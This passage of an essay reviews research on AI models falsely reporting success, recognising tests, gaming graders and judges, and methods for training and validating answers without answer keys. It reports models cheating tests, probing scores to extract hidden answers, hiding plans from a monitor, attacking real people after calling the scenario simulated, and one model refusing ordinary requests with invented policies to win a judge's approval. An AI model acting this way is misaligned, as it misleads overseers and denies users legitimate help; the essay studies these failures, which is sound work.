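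Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader can't tell that part of the work is missing, a model may score better by skipping a difficult part than by trying it and visibly failing. Such grading works like an approval reward. This explanation fits the observation that models tended to skip parts where they were most likely to make mistakes and that a program couldn't easily check. If it is right, the models did transfer what they learned in training, which was to look successful.

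Another possibility is that good behaviour on well-graded tasks failed to carry over to hard-to-check work. When a program tests a model's code, it doesn't grade the written summary, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages an honest report. Whether the model reports honestly on a research project then depends on what it learned elsewhere. Damani and colleagues similarly found that ordinary training on correct answers made a model's confidence less reliable on new subjects. Greenblatt says poor generalisation may contribute, and is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded every current training task perfectly.

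The models may also lack ability. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, and Opus 4.6, which can handle five times as much, left fewer tasks badly incomplete. A model can also miss a flaw until someone asks about it, since the question is a hint. This could explain the faulty set of questions, but it explains the failed setup script poorly, because the error messages were explicit and the model knew about them when asked. Running out of room might make a model stop early, but it doesn't explain why the model reports that it has finished.

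Limited ability therefore probably explains some of the bad work but not all of the misleading reports. We can't tell from Greenblatt's examples whether poor grading or failed transfer caused those reports, because they would look the same either way. Everyday use provides no comparison group, but a developer could create one by training two copies of a model, one with the poorly graded tasks and one without, and comparing how often each overstates its success on new work.

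The examples also don't show how common the problem is, because Greenblatt chose them to illustrate it and often runs models unsupervised on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of it. In April he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it.

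#### Tasks that nobody can complete

Researchers can use impossible tasks to measure false claims of success without judging the quality of the work, because any claim to have done such a task properly is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results on impossible coding tasks from developers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. False claims were therefore common when models could not succeed, though most real tasks are at least partly achievable. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

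Newer models cheat less on some tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, gives tentative results for Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first, some of the cases that the automatic grader marked as cheating looked like grader errors, because the model's account of its solution sounded honest. Someone who read only that account would have missed that the numbers in the code were different, which changed what the solution did in a meaningful way.

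### Recognising tests

Several groups have measured how often models recognise that they are in a test, which would let them behave better there than on open questions:

| Model | Measure | Result | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models in reinforcement learning | Awareness of being tested | 20.6% | 1–2% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests it correctly identified | 80% | 72% |
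| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed that it suspected a test | 2.3% | 11% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% | 36% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Cases in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | – |

The first row comes from *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research. Some of the models he describes searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. The Opus 4.6 figures come from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. That model rarely mentioned its suspicions that it was being tested, so someone who read only its replies would have missed most of them.

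Anthropic got the 43% figure by having one model examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations and another score the findings. A conversation counted if awareness of a test appeared to affect something Mythos 5.2 chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises this reporting for giving little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. It might have made the model more careful or less careful.

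The 96% figure from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) shows that the model nearly always considered the possibility of a test. It doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test during real use. Suppose it handles 100 tests and 100 real tasks, and suspects a test in 96 of the tests. Its suspicions are right only 52% of the time if it also suspects a test in 90 of the real tasks, but 95% of the time if it suspects one in just 5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues therefore analysed both how inclined models are to make this distinction and how well they can make it, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

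A security incident in July 2026 shows how dangerous such a suspicion can be. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So when a model says that something is probably a test, it may be making an excuse rather than stating what it believes.

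#### Knowing whether there is an answer key

Recognising a test also differs from recognising that a question has an answer key. In many alignment evaluations, another model judges the conversation without stored answers. A student who asks for homework help, however, is a real user whose question has a known answer. A model may identify an alignment evaluation by its contrived story or by an unusually convenient chance to misbehave, but neither clue indicates whether anyone knows the answer to a scientific question.

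Distinguishing tasks with known answers from open questions is probably easier than recognising tests, since it takes only broad knowledge. The test-recognition figures add little to this point, but they suggest models are sensitive to who might be checking their work.

It matters more whether their behaviour changes. In the same tests, Fable 5.2 cheated on one task 34% of the time. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This is only one task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. The line might also have reminded the model to behave well, without making it think about whether anyone would check.

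Other evidence on the effect of test awareness is mixed. Hobbhahn describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. If that holds for help with open questions, an assistant will look more honest in experiments than in use. But when Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 very alert to tests, the finished model was less alert and better behaved. The two interventions differ because changing the training data can also change the model's values or habits. Neither result shows how an assistant would treat a rater who has a sincere question and no way to check the answer.

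### Relying on AI for alignment research

Developers already rely on models for hard-to-check work, including in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic argued for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable".

Anthropic tests released models with automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, models from several companies improved a great deal during 2025, and fairly simple additions to training removed some kinds of misbehaviour. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, but says other tests and users' impressions are consistent with it.

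He is much less positive about hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Anthropic's scalable oversight research was one of the most direct attempts to improve models on these tasks. It focused on them for much of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks researchers have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help. If so, the lack of progress may partly reflect a shortage of good test tasks.

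Leike argues that alignment research can advance anyway, because success in much of it is easy to verify. Researchers can score methods for learning from weak supervisors by the share of the performance gap recovered, and safeguards by how well they withstand automated attacks. For work that is harder to verify, a team could write detailed marking criteria and revise them whenever models find ways to exploit them. If models have poor judgment about which ideas are promising, they could try many, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. The goal is a model that is as good at alignment research as people are and more trustworthy, which could then work on aligning superhuman systems. People could still read and understand its work.

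#### Judgment inside crisp tasks

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis's paper, replied in the comments that researchers can't cleanly separate crisp tasks from fuzzy judgment. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. A program can check that the code runs, but not whether the model left out a plot that would have changed the conclusion. These decisions occur throughout the work, and there are too many for people to check them all. If copies of one model do most of the work, they are also likely to make the same mistakes, whereas human research groups often catch each other's.

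Leike agrees that shared mistakes are a concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to adjust their instructions when they notice a pattern. He thinks most small judgment calls don't matter much. He also argues that an AI doing research at human level doesn't need to generalise far beyond human ability, because developers can train it on examples from alignment researchers doing the same work. That would make its training more like its actual work, but would also teach it any mistakes those researchers share.

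The dispute therefore depends on whether people can find the few judgment calls that do matter. Greenblatt's example of the merged solutions supports Pfau. A careful reader could have spotted the cheating from the summary, but nothing in it indicated which part needed careful reading. The example also gives Leike some support, since a single direct question revealed the problem.

#### Errors without any intent to deceive

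Bowkis and colleagues develop the pessimistic case in more detail. They imagine a series of AI models, each helping people decide whether the next is safe. Even if none of the models deliberately sabotages the work, the result could be a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment.

Researchers have to assess a powerful model through substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Judging how much those results reveal about the powerful model is a fuzzy task, and people often get it wrong. If developers use human approval to train AI models to do research, the training will reduce the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, a model might put a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

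Combining studies can also lead to overconfidence if their errors are related, even if every study is sound and reports its uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and makes every study wrong, the chance is at least 10%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that depend on the same theory.

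They don't regard models' success at writing as evidence that skills transfer from tasks with clear answers to hard tasks without them, because people can judge much writing reliably enough for developers to train models on it directly. For research, a developer might instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn only what they measure. Rewarding a model for rater accuracy has the same weakness if the answer key is flawed.

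Other fields correct many such errors when later results contradict them. A note from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares alignment with making AI more profitable. A developer can test a trading model with pretend money and then with real money, learning from each test, but nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out whether the assessment was right. One commenter was more hopeful because progress has so far been rapid but continuous, so each model has differed only modestly from the one before. Leike's plan also relies on small steps, which make old evidence more likely to still apply but don't help if the same error affects every assessment.

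### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on the kind of crisp task Leike had in mind. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. A separate server held the correct answers and returned the share of the performance gap each method recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues introduced.

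The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The copies of Claude had recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then tested two of the resulting methods on tasks not used in the search, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds that the team could adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks but not the methods themselves.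 Such adjustments are harder on open questions, because nobody has answers to check the settings against.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the most effective method, but according to the technical report, it used a different method, which had recovered 78% of the gap on chatbot replies. That method needed the strong model to have clear preferences between replies, and the preferences measured in Sonnet 4 were too weak. The team suspects that a better way of asking for them would have helped. This is only one trial, but it shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee success on a large one.

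#### Gaming the score

The 97% is also less impressive than the same score on fresh questions would be. The copies of Claude could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they chose methods partly by their scores on the test itself. Some trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best.

Some also used the score to extract the hidden answers. They changed the prediction for only one question and checked whether the score rose. For example, on a test with 1,000 questions, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible result is 90%, this raises the recovered share by about 0.3 points. When a question has only two possible answers, any change in the score shows which is right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found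 that limiting submissions prevented this only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

On the mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model. On the coding problems, another ran the solutions to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block them.

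To catch shortcuts, the researchers included test questions that were harder or came from other sources, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on those too. A shortcut can therefore pass a test of transfer if the new questions share the pattern it exploits. Choosing the most common answer works well on competition mathematics, but in 1870 it would have favoured the luminiferous aether, which physicists later rejected. One commenter on Leike's post objected more broadly that researchers can always calculate the share of the gap recovered, but it may not reflect the difficult part of supervising a superhuman model.

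#### A wider search for fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. For each kind, the copies optimised several benchmarks at once. The researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas its arithmetic mean would be 60%.

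The best methods closed 82% of the distance for deception, 40% for making claims that a source doesn't support, 39% for hiding uncertainty and 26% for giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. Improvements from optimising only one benchmark did not generalise, which is some evidence that varying the scored tasks helps.

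A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. The AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate doesn't show that the monitor would catch one that was.

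Three of these four failures (deception, unsupported claims and hidden uncertainty) would make an assistant dishonest by the definition used here. The improvements carried over to unfamiliar tests, but the answers on all of those tests could be scored. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, limit their conclusions to problems that researchers can measure. An automated researcher has no score to improve if a kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark yet. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

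## Training and testing without an answer key

Anthropic's automated researchers could only improve what someone had found a way to score. For open questions, which have no stored answers to score against, the easiest substitute is a judge's approval, but a model can learn to win approval with wrong answers.

### A judge in place of the key

Kenton and colleagues measured this danger in their main experiment. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run where they used it to set the reward.

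In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of verdicts that said it was. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and the judge read its short critique along with the solution. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the model earned 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

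| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45,

or 45% of the accuracy lost by not having a key. In absolute terms this is only 2 percentage points, based on three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the key.

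Comparing peak accuracy, however, makes the judge-alone runs look better than they would in practice. Their accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, so a trainer needs an answer key to know when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On questions without known answers, the trainer would have to stop at an arbitrary point, so the critic could raise accuracy by much more than 2 points.

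The judge-alone solver learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or the critic, like those in the letter puzzle. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver trained with a critic didn't learn to write such remarks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

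The critic was not an honest assistant. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. The reward could also override bad instructions. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers.

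Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, since they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first response. This makes sense if the goal is a better solver. But a person with an open question would then get an answer from a model trained with a critic, and no help in judging that answer.

#### Limits on the critic

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques, so the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain. Even with a limit, the critiques contained bold type, capital letters and insistent claims of catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless trainers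 restrict them.

When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fifty words, a single critique no longer kept its verdicts reliable. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy to nearly the level of the stronger judge. The extra round had made no difference with the stronger judge.

Other reasonable ideas failed. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and asking for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than using no critic. The researchers could compare these designs because they had an answer key. Someone training only on questions without known answers might notice that the critic was winning too often, but would have trouble choosing the best design.

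#### Tricks that work on every question

Models trained with the answer key earned much higher rewards on training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller for models trained with a judge. Using only a fifth of the training problems widened the gap considerably for models trained with the key, but only slightly for those trained with a judge.

When a judge gives the reward, the reward measures approval, so this may be less encouraging about transfer than it looks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. A false remark that persuades the judge about a geometry problem may work just as well on an algebra problem. If the trick succeeds on a few questions, the model could then learn to use it on all the others, including those without known answers.

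They say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to domains without verifiable truth. In such domains, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Results differ even within mathematics. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

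### A stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and measuring the results with a more powerful one. Liu, Yu and colleagues had already tried something very similar in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using general requests such as essays and advice. They used gpt-oss-120b's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, then used the Qwen3 models as judges to train other models.

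Some of the small judges gave only a score. Every model trained with one of these eventually scored high with its own judge while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Other small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own reasoning before giving a score. Models trained with these judges also kept improving in gpt-oss-120b's scoring.

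The best of these models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

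Even with instructions rewritten to warn it about the trick, gpt-oss-120b gave high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. In creative writing, the model scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

Testing the judges in advance didn't reveal the problems that appeared in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Training with the first led to falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, and training with the second led to the refusals. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how accurate it will be when a model is learning to exploit it.

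A person could spot this failure by reading a single answer, but an equally effective trick in a technical argument might be much harder to notice. The small judges had also learned from gpt-oss-120b, so they may have shared its weaknesses. A judge from a different training process would be a better test, but the trick also worked on one such judge, GPT-4.1.

### A limited number of expert reviews

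Experts can correct a weak judge during training by reviewing some of the answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for alignment research experiments and used a copy of the same model as the judge. At regular intervals, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the expert and reviewed the latest plans. They trained the judge to reproduce these reviews, then continued the training. In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert.

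They compared the results with training on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. The table shows how much of the improvement from that training each method achieved.

| Method | Research plans | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 39% | 8% |
| Weak judge with marking criteria based on expert reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer reviews | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
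| Weak judge retrained on expert reviews | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer |

For the stories, retraining also gave the full improvement, but it reduced the number of reviews only by a factor of three. The figures in the first row depend on expert checks too, because Ye and Benton used such checks to find when training started to do harm.

The experts' written reasons were important. When the judge learned only from their scores, the story-writing model began to exploit the judge within 200 training steps of each update. The judge did about as well learning from the written reasons alone as from the reasons and scores together.

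Even the reduced number of reviews is large. The smaller of the two retraining runs for research plans began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. If human experts spent half an hour on each review, the first 3,000 would take 1,500 hours.

This method depends less on transfer than the rater-accuracy reward does, because the reviews cover the same task and the model's most recent answers. But it requires experts who, given enough time, can judge those answers. If the experts share a mistake, the judge will learn it. Ye and Benton measured success by the expert model's scores, so a model that had learned to fool the expert would have appeared to succeed.

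### Checking the rule that produces the answers

People who can't judge individual answers may still be able to judge the general rule behind them. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) uses this idea as the basis for a training method later called imitative generalization. In his example, a trainer has a large set of past forecasts with known outcomes and wants answers to important questions about the coming years.

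The method looks for written guidance, *z*, that people find plausible and that helps them answer the questions in *K*, the set with known answers. It gives each possible guidance text a score:

score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + the sum of log *P*(*y* | *q*, *z*) over the questions in *K*.

Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the guidance *z* before seeing how well it works, and *P*(*y* | *q*, *z*) is the probability that a person using it assigns to the stored answer *y* for question *q*.

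Suppose a hospital has 20 labelled X-rays, ten with fractures and ten without. By chance, all ten X-rays with fractures came from a machine that prints a small stamp in the corner. A model trained on the labels might learn to look for either the fracture or the stamp. With imitative generalization, the model has to write its rule down. Suppose also that people give the correct label a probability of 0.9 with either rule and 0.5 without one. The logarithms are natural.

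| Guidance | Plausibility | Log plausibility | Log fit to the 20 labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark line across the bone means a fracture | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.11 | −4.41 |
| A stamp in the corner means a fracture | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −2.11 | −11.32 |
| Nothing in the picture helps | 0.5 | −0.69 | −13.86 | −14.56 |

The two rules fit the labels equally well, but people consider the stamp a very unlikely sign of a fracture, so the first rule is preferred.

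The trainer then gives the winning rule to people and asks them to use it to label a random sample of new X-rays, some from other machines. A model learns to imitate these labels and then labels the remaining new X-rays. The model only has to generalise from a random sample to the rest of the same collection, which neural networks usually do well. People handle the harder generalisation, from the old X-rays to the new ones, by applying a rule they understand.

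The second part of the score is a logarithmic version of the rater-accuracy reward. But here the assistance is a single text that must work for every question, and people also judge whether the text makes sense. An assistant can no longer gain by using a different misleading argument on each question.

People can also misjudge whether guidance is plausible. In 1870, physicists would have found guidance based on the luminiferous aether very plausible, and in many cases it would have agreed with the known results. Because the method replaces the model's assumptions with people's assumptions, it helps only where people's are better.

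In practice, useful guidance may also be far too long to read. To compete with an ordinary neural network, *z* has to contain everything the network has learned from the data. Replying later to a reader, Christiano said he expected *z* to be roughly as large as the network itself. He wrote that finding such a text seemed really hard and perhaps amounted to restating the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* similarly describes the proposal as very general, with details left to be worked out.

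Rare failures also remain possible. A reader of Christiano's post imagined a model that gives catastrophic answers so rarely that it probably won't give one in training. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is about 10% during training on 1,000 human answers and about 63% over 10,000 questions in use. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of answers and that rare failures need a separate solution.

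### Checking answers against each other

An assistant's answers can contradict each other, and a tester can notice this without an answer key. Suppose an assistant says there is a 70% chance that a conjecture is true and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it is false. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is too high by 10 percentage points or more.

Consistency is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, because the author policy passes every consistency test whenever people's beliefs are consistent. If a trainer rewards consistency alone, a model can also get the maximum reward by assigning a probability of 50% to everything.

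Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, used a different consistency check as one step in screening answers to unsolved questions. A model reads an answer, infers what question it seems to address, and compares that with the original question. This can catch an answer to an easier question but not a wrong answer to the right one, so the researchers combined it with checks of facts, logic and overall correctness.

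### Validators for unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues selected 500 questions from about 3 million unanswered ones on the Stack Exchange websites, covering subjects including mathematics, physics, programming, history and science fiction. Each had been online for at least two years and had attracted considerable interest. The researchers had models answer the questions and used other models, which they call validators, to decide which answers were worth an expert's time.

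The researchers couldn't develop the validators on the unsolved questions, because nobody knew which verdicts were right. Instead, they used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and relied on the validators' performance carrying over to the unsolved ones. As a small test of whether it would carry over, they tried the same validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers and saw a similar pattern of results.

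The strictest design ran each check three times and passed an answer only if it succeeded every time, with two different models in agreement. The published percentages for the exam questions correspond to these counts:

| Answer | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 49 |
| Wrong | 24 | 411 |

Of the 40 answers that passed, 16 were correct. This precision of 40% was the highest of any design, but the validator also rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. Overall, 85.4% of its verdicts were right, while rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time. The validator is still useful for deciding what to read, since an answer that passed was about three times as likely to be correct as one picked at random. Simply asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether an answer was correct gave a precision of 13%, no better than picking at random.

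On the unsolved questions, 144 answers from various models passed validation. People were able to check 91 of them and found 10 (11%) correct. One common error, which the validators missed, was citing sources that don't exist.

The drop from 40% to 11% could have happened even if the validators worked as well on the unsolved questions as on the exam questions, because precision also depends on how many of the answers are correct, and the unsolved questions were harder. On the exam questions, the strictest validator passed about 25% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same but only 3% of the answers were correct, about 12% of the answers that passed would be correct. The 3% is plausible, since people accepted only one answer in a separate check of 100 from four models. To find out whether the validators got worse, experts would also have to check the rejected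 answers and count how many were correct.

Nie and colleagues also found that validators can't reliably compare models. Four of the five models they tested ranked first under at least one validator. The simpler validators tended to overrate answers from their own model or from others by the same developer. The researchers therefore publish the answers on a website where experts can review them, and count a question as solved only after people have verified the answer.

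The models in that study are now out of date, but newer work raises the same question about transfer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares ways of checking mathematical proofs, including a validator trained on labelled errors. Training raised the validator's score from 70.4 to 89.6 on Putnam competition problems. On the First Proof problems, which were not in its training data, the score rose only from 58.0 to 62.3. On a third set it fell slightly, from 84.7 to 83.2.

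### Questions that somebody settles later

Some open questions eventually get an answer, which can then be used to grade the assistance an AI gave earlier. For example, an event can settle a forecast, and a proof can settle a mathematical question that had been open for decades.

One recent case concerns multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that describes how the number of steps grows. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, and the exponent can't be below 2 because the answer has *n*² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. In 2021, while the question was open, Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication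 Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* said that opinions about it rested on a sense of how the world should be.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. Maier reports that on November 24 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is also at least 9/4, along with a formal version of the result for the proof checker Lean. The October result was enough to mark a claim that the exponent was above 2.3 as wrong, but the claim that it was 2 could be marked wrong only after the November result.

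To use this as a test, a researcher would need a record made while the question was open, containing the assistant's text, its stated probability, and the rater's probability before and after reading the text. Suppose that in 2021 a rater gave a 60% chance that the exponent was 2. One assistant emphasised what experts expected, and the rater moved to 80%. Another pointed out how little progress there had been in ruling out higher values, and the rater moved to 50%. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, which is that the exponent isn't 2.

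| Assistance | Probability that the exponent isn't 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −1.32 |
| Emphasises experts' expectations | 20% | −2.32 |
| Emphasises the lack of progress | 50% | −1.00 |

The first assistant made the rater's judgment worse, but it may have honestly reported its own estimate of 80%. One outcome can't show whether an assistant's probabilities are honest or well calibrated, so a researcher would need many such questions.

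Questions like this one are especially valuable because many experts expected the wrong answer. An assistant following the author policy would have said 2, but one that knew more itself might have expressed more doubt.

Using questions that are settled only later also reduces the problem of models that behave differently when nobody can check. Nobody has the answer yet when the model helps, so it can't detect an answer key. It could still guess which questions are likely to be settled soon and be more careful with those.

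#### Keeping the answer out of the test

If nobody saved the assistance at the time, researchers can ask an older model whose training ended before the question was settled, but they have to keep the solution away from it. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematics problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, and 90 that are still open. They tested seven AI agents on 40 of the solved problems. Without internet access, no agent solved more than 7. With access, one solved 27, but when agents succeeded, they had nearly always found the published solution.

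A cut-off date may not be enough when an AI system helped solve a problem, because a later model from the same developer could have learned from the work that produced the solution. According to the published material, an AI system supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems, and an OpenAI model was involved in 46 of those. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude such problems separately for each model. Their benchmark tests whether agents can prove results, but the same problems could also be used to test whether agents can help a rater judge them.

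#### Why settled questions are not typical

The questions that get settled are mostly those that existing methods, and increasingly AI, can settle. An assistant may give much better advice on these questions than on the rest. Suppose researchers save its advice on 1,000 open questions, and 100 of them are settled within a year. If the advice was right on 90 of those 100 but on only 450 of the other 900, a check of the settled questions would show 90% accuracy, while accuracy across all 1,000 was 54%.

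Whether a claim is true or false can also affect whether it gets settled. A single counterexample can disprove a general claim, but a proof must cover every case. For 38 of the 90 open problems in OpenFrontiers, a program could confirm one of the two possible answers by checking a finite object. If false conjectures are settled sooner, an assistant that doubts every conjecture will look better than it should.

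Researchers then choose among the available questions. Mathematics accounts for 93% of the 12,151 problems in the wider OpenFrontiers collection. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) favours problems in mathematics and theoretical physics whose proposed solutions people can check fairly objectively. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks used problems whose proposed solutions a program can check, but that the vast majority of open problems need a general proof. Questions about values, or about whether an AI system is safe to release, hardly appear in these collections.

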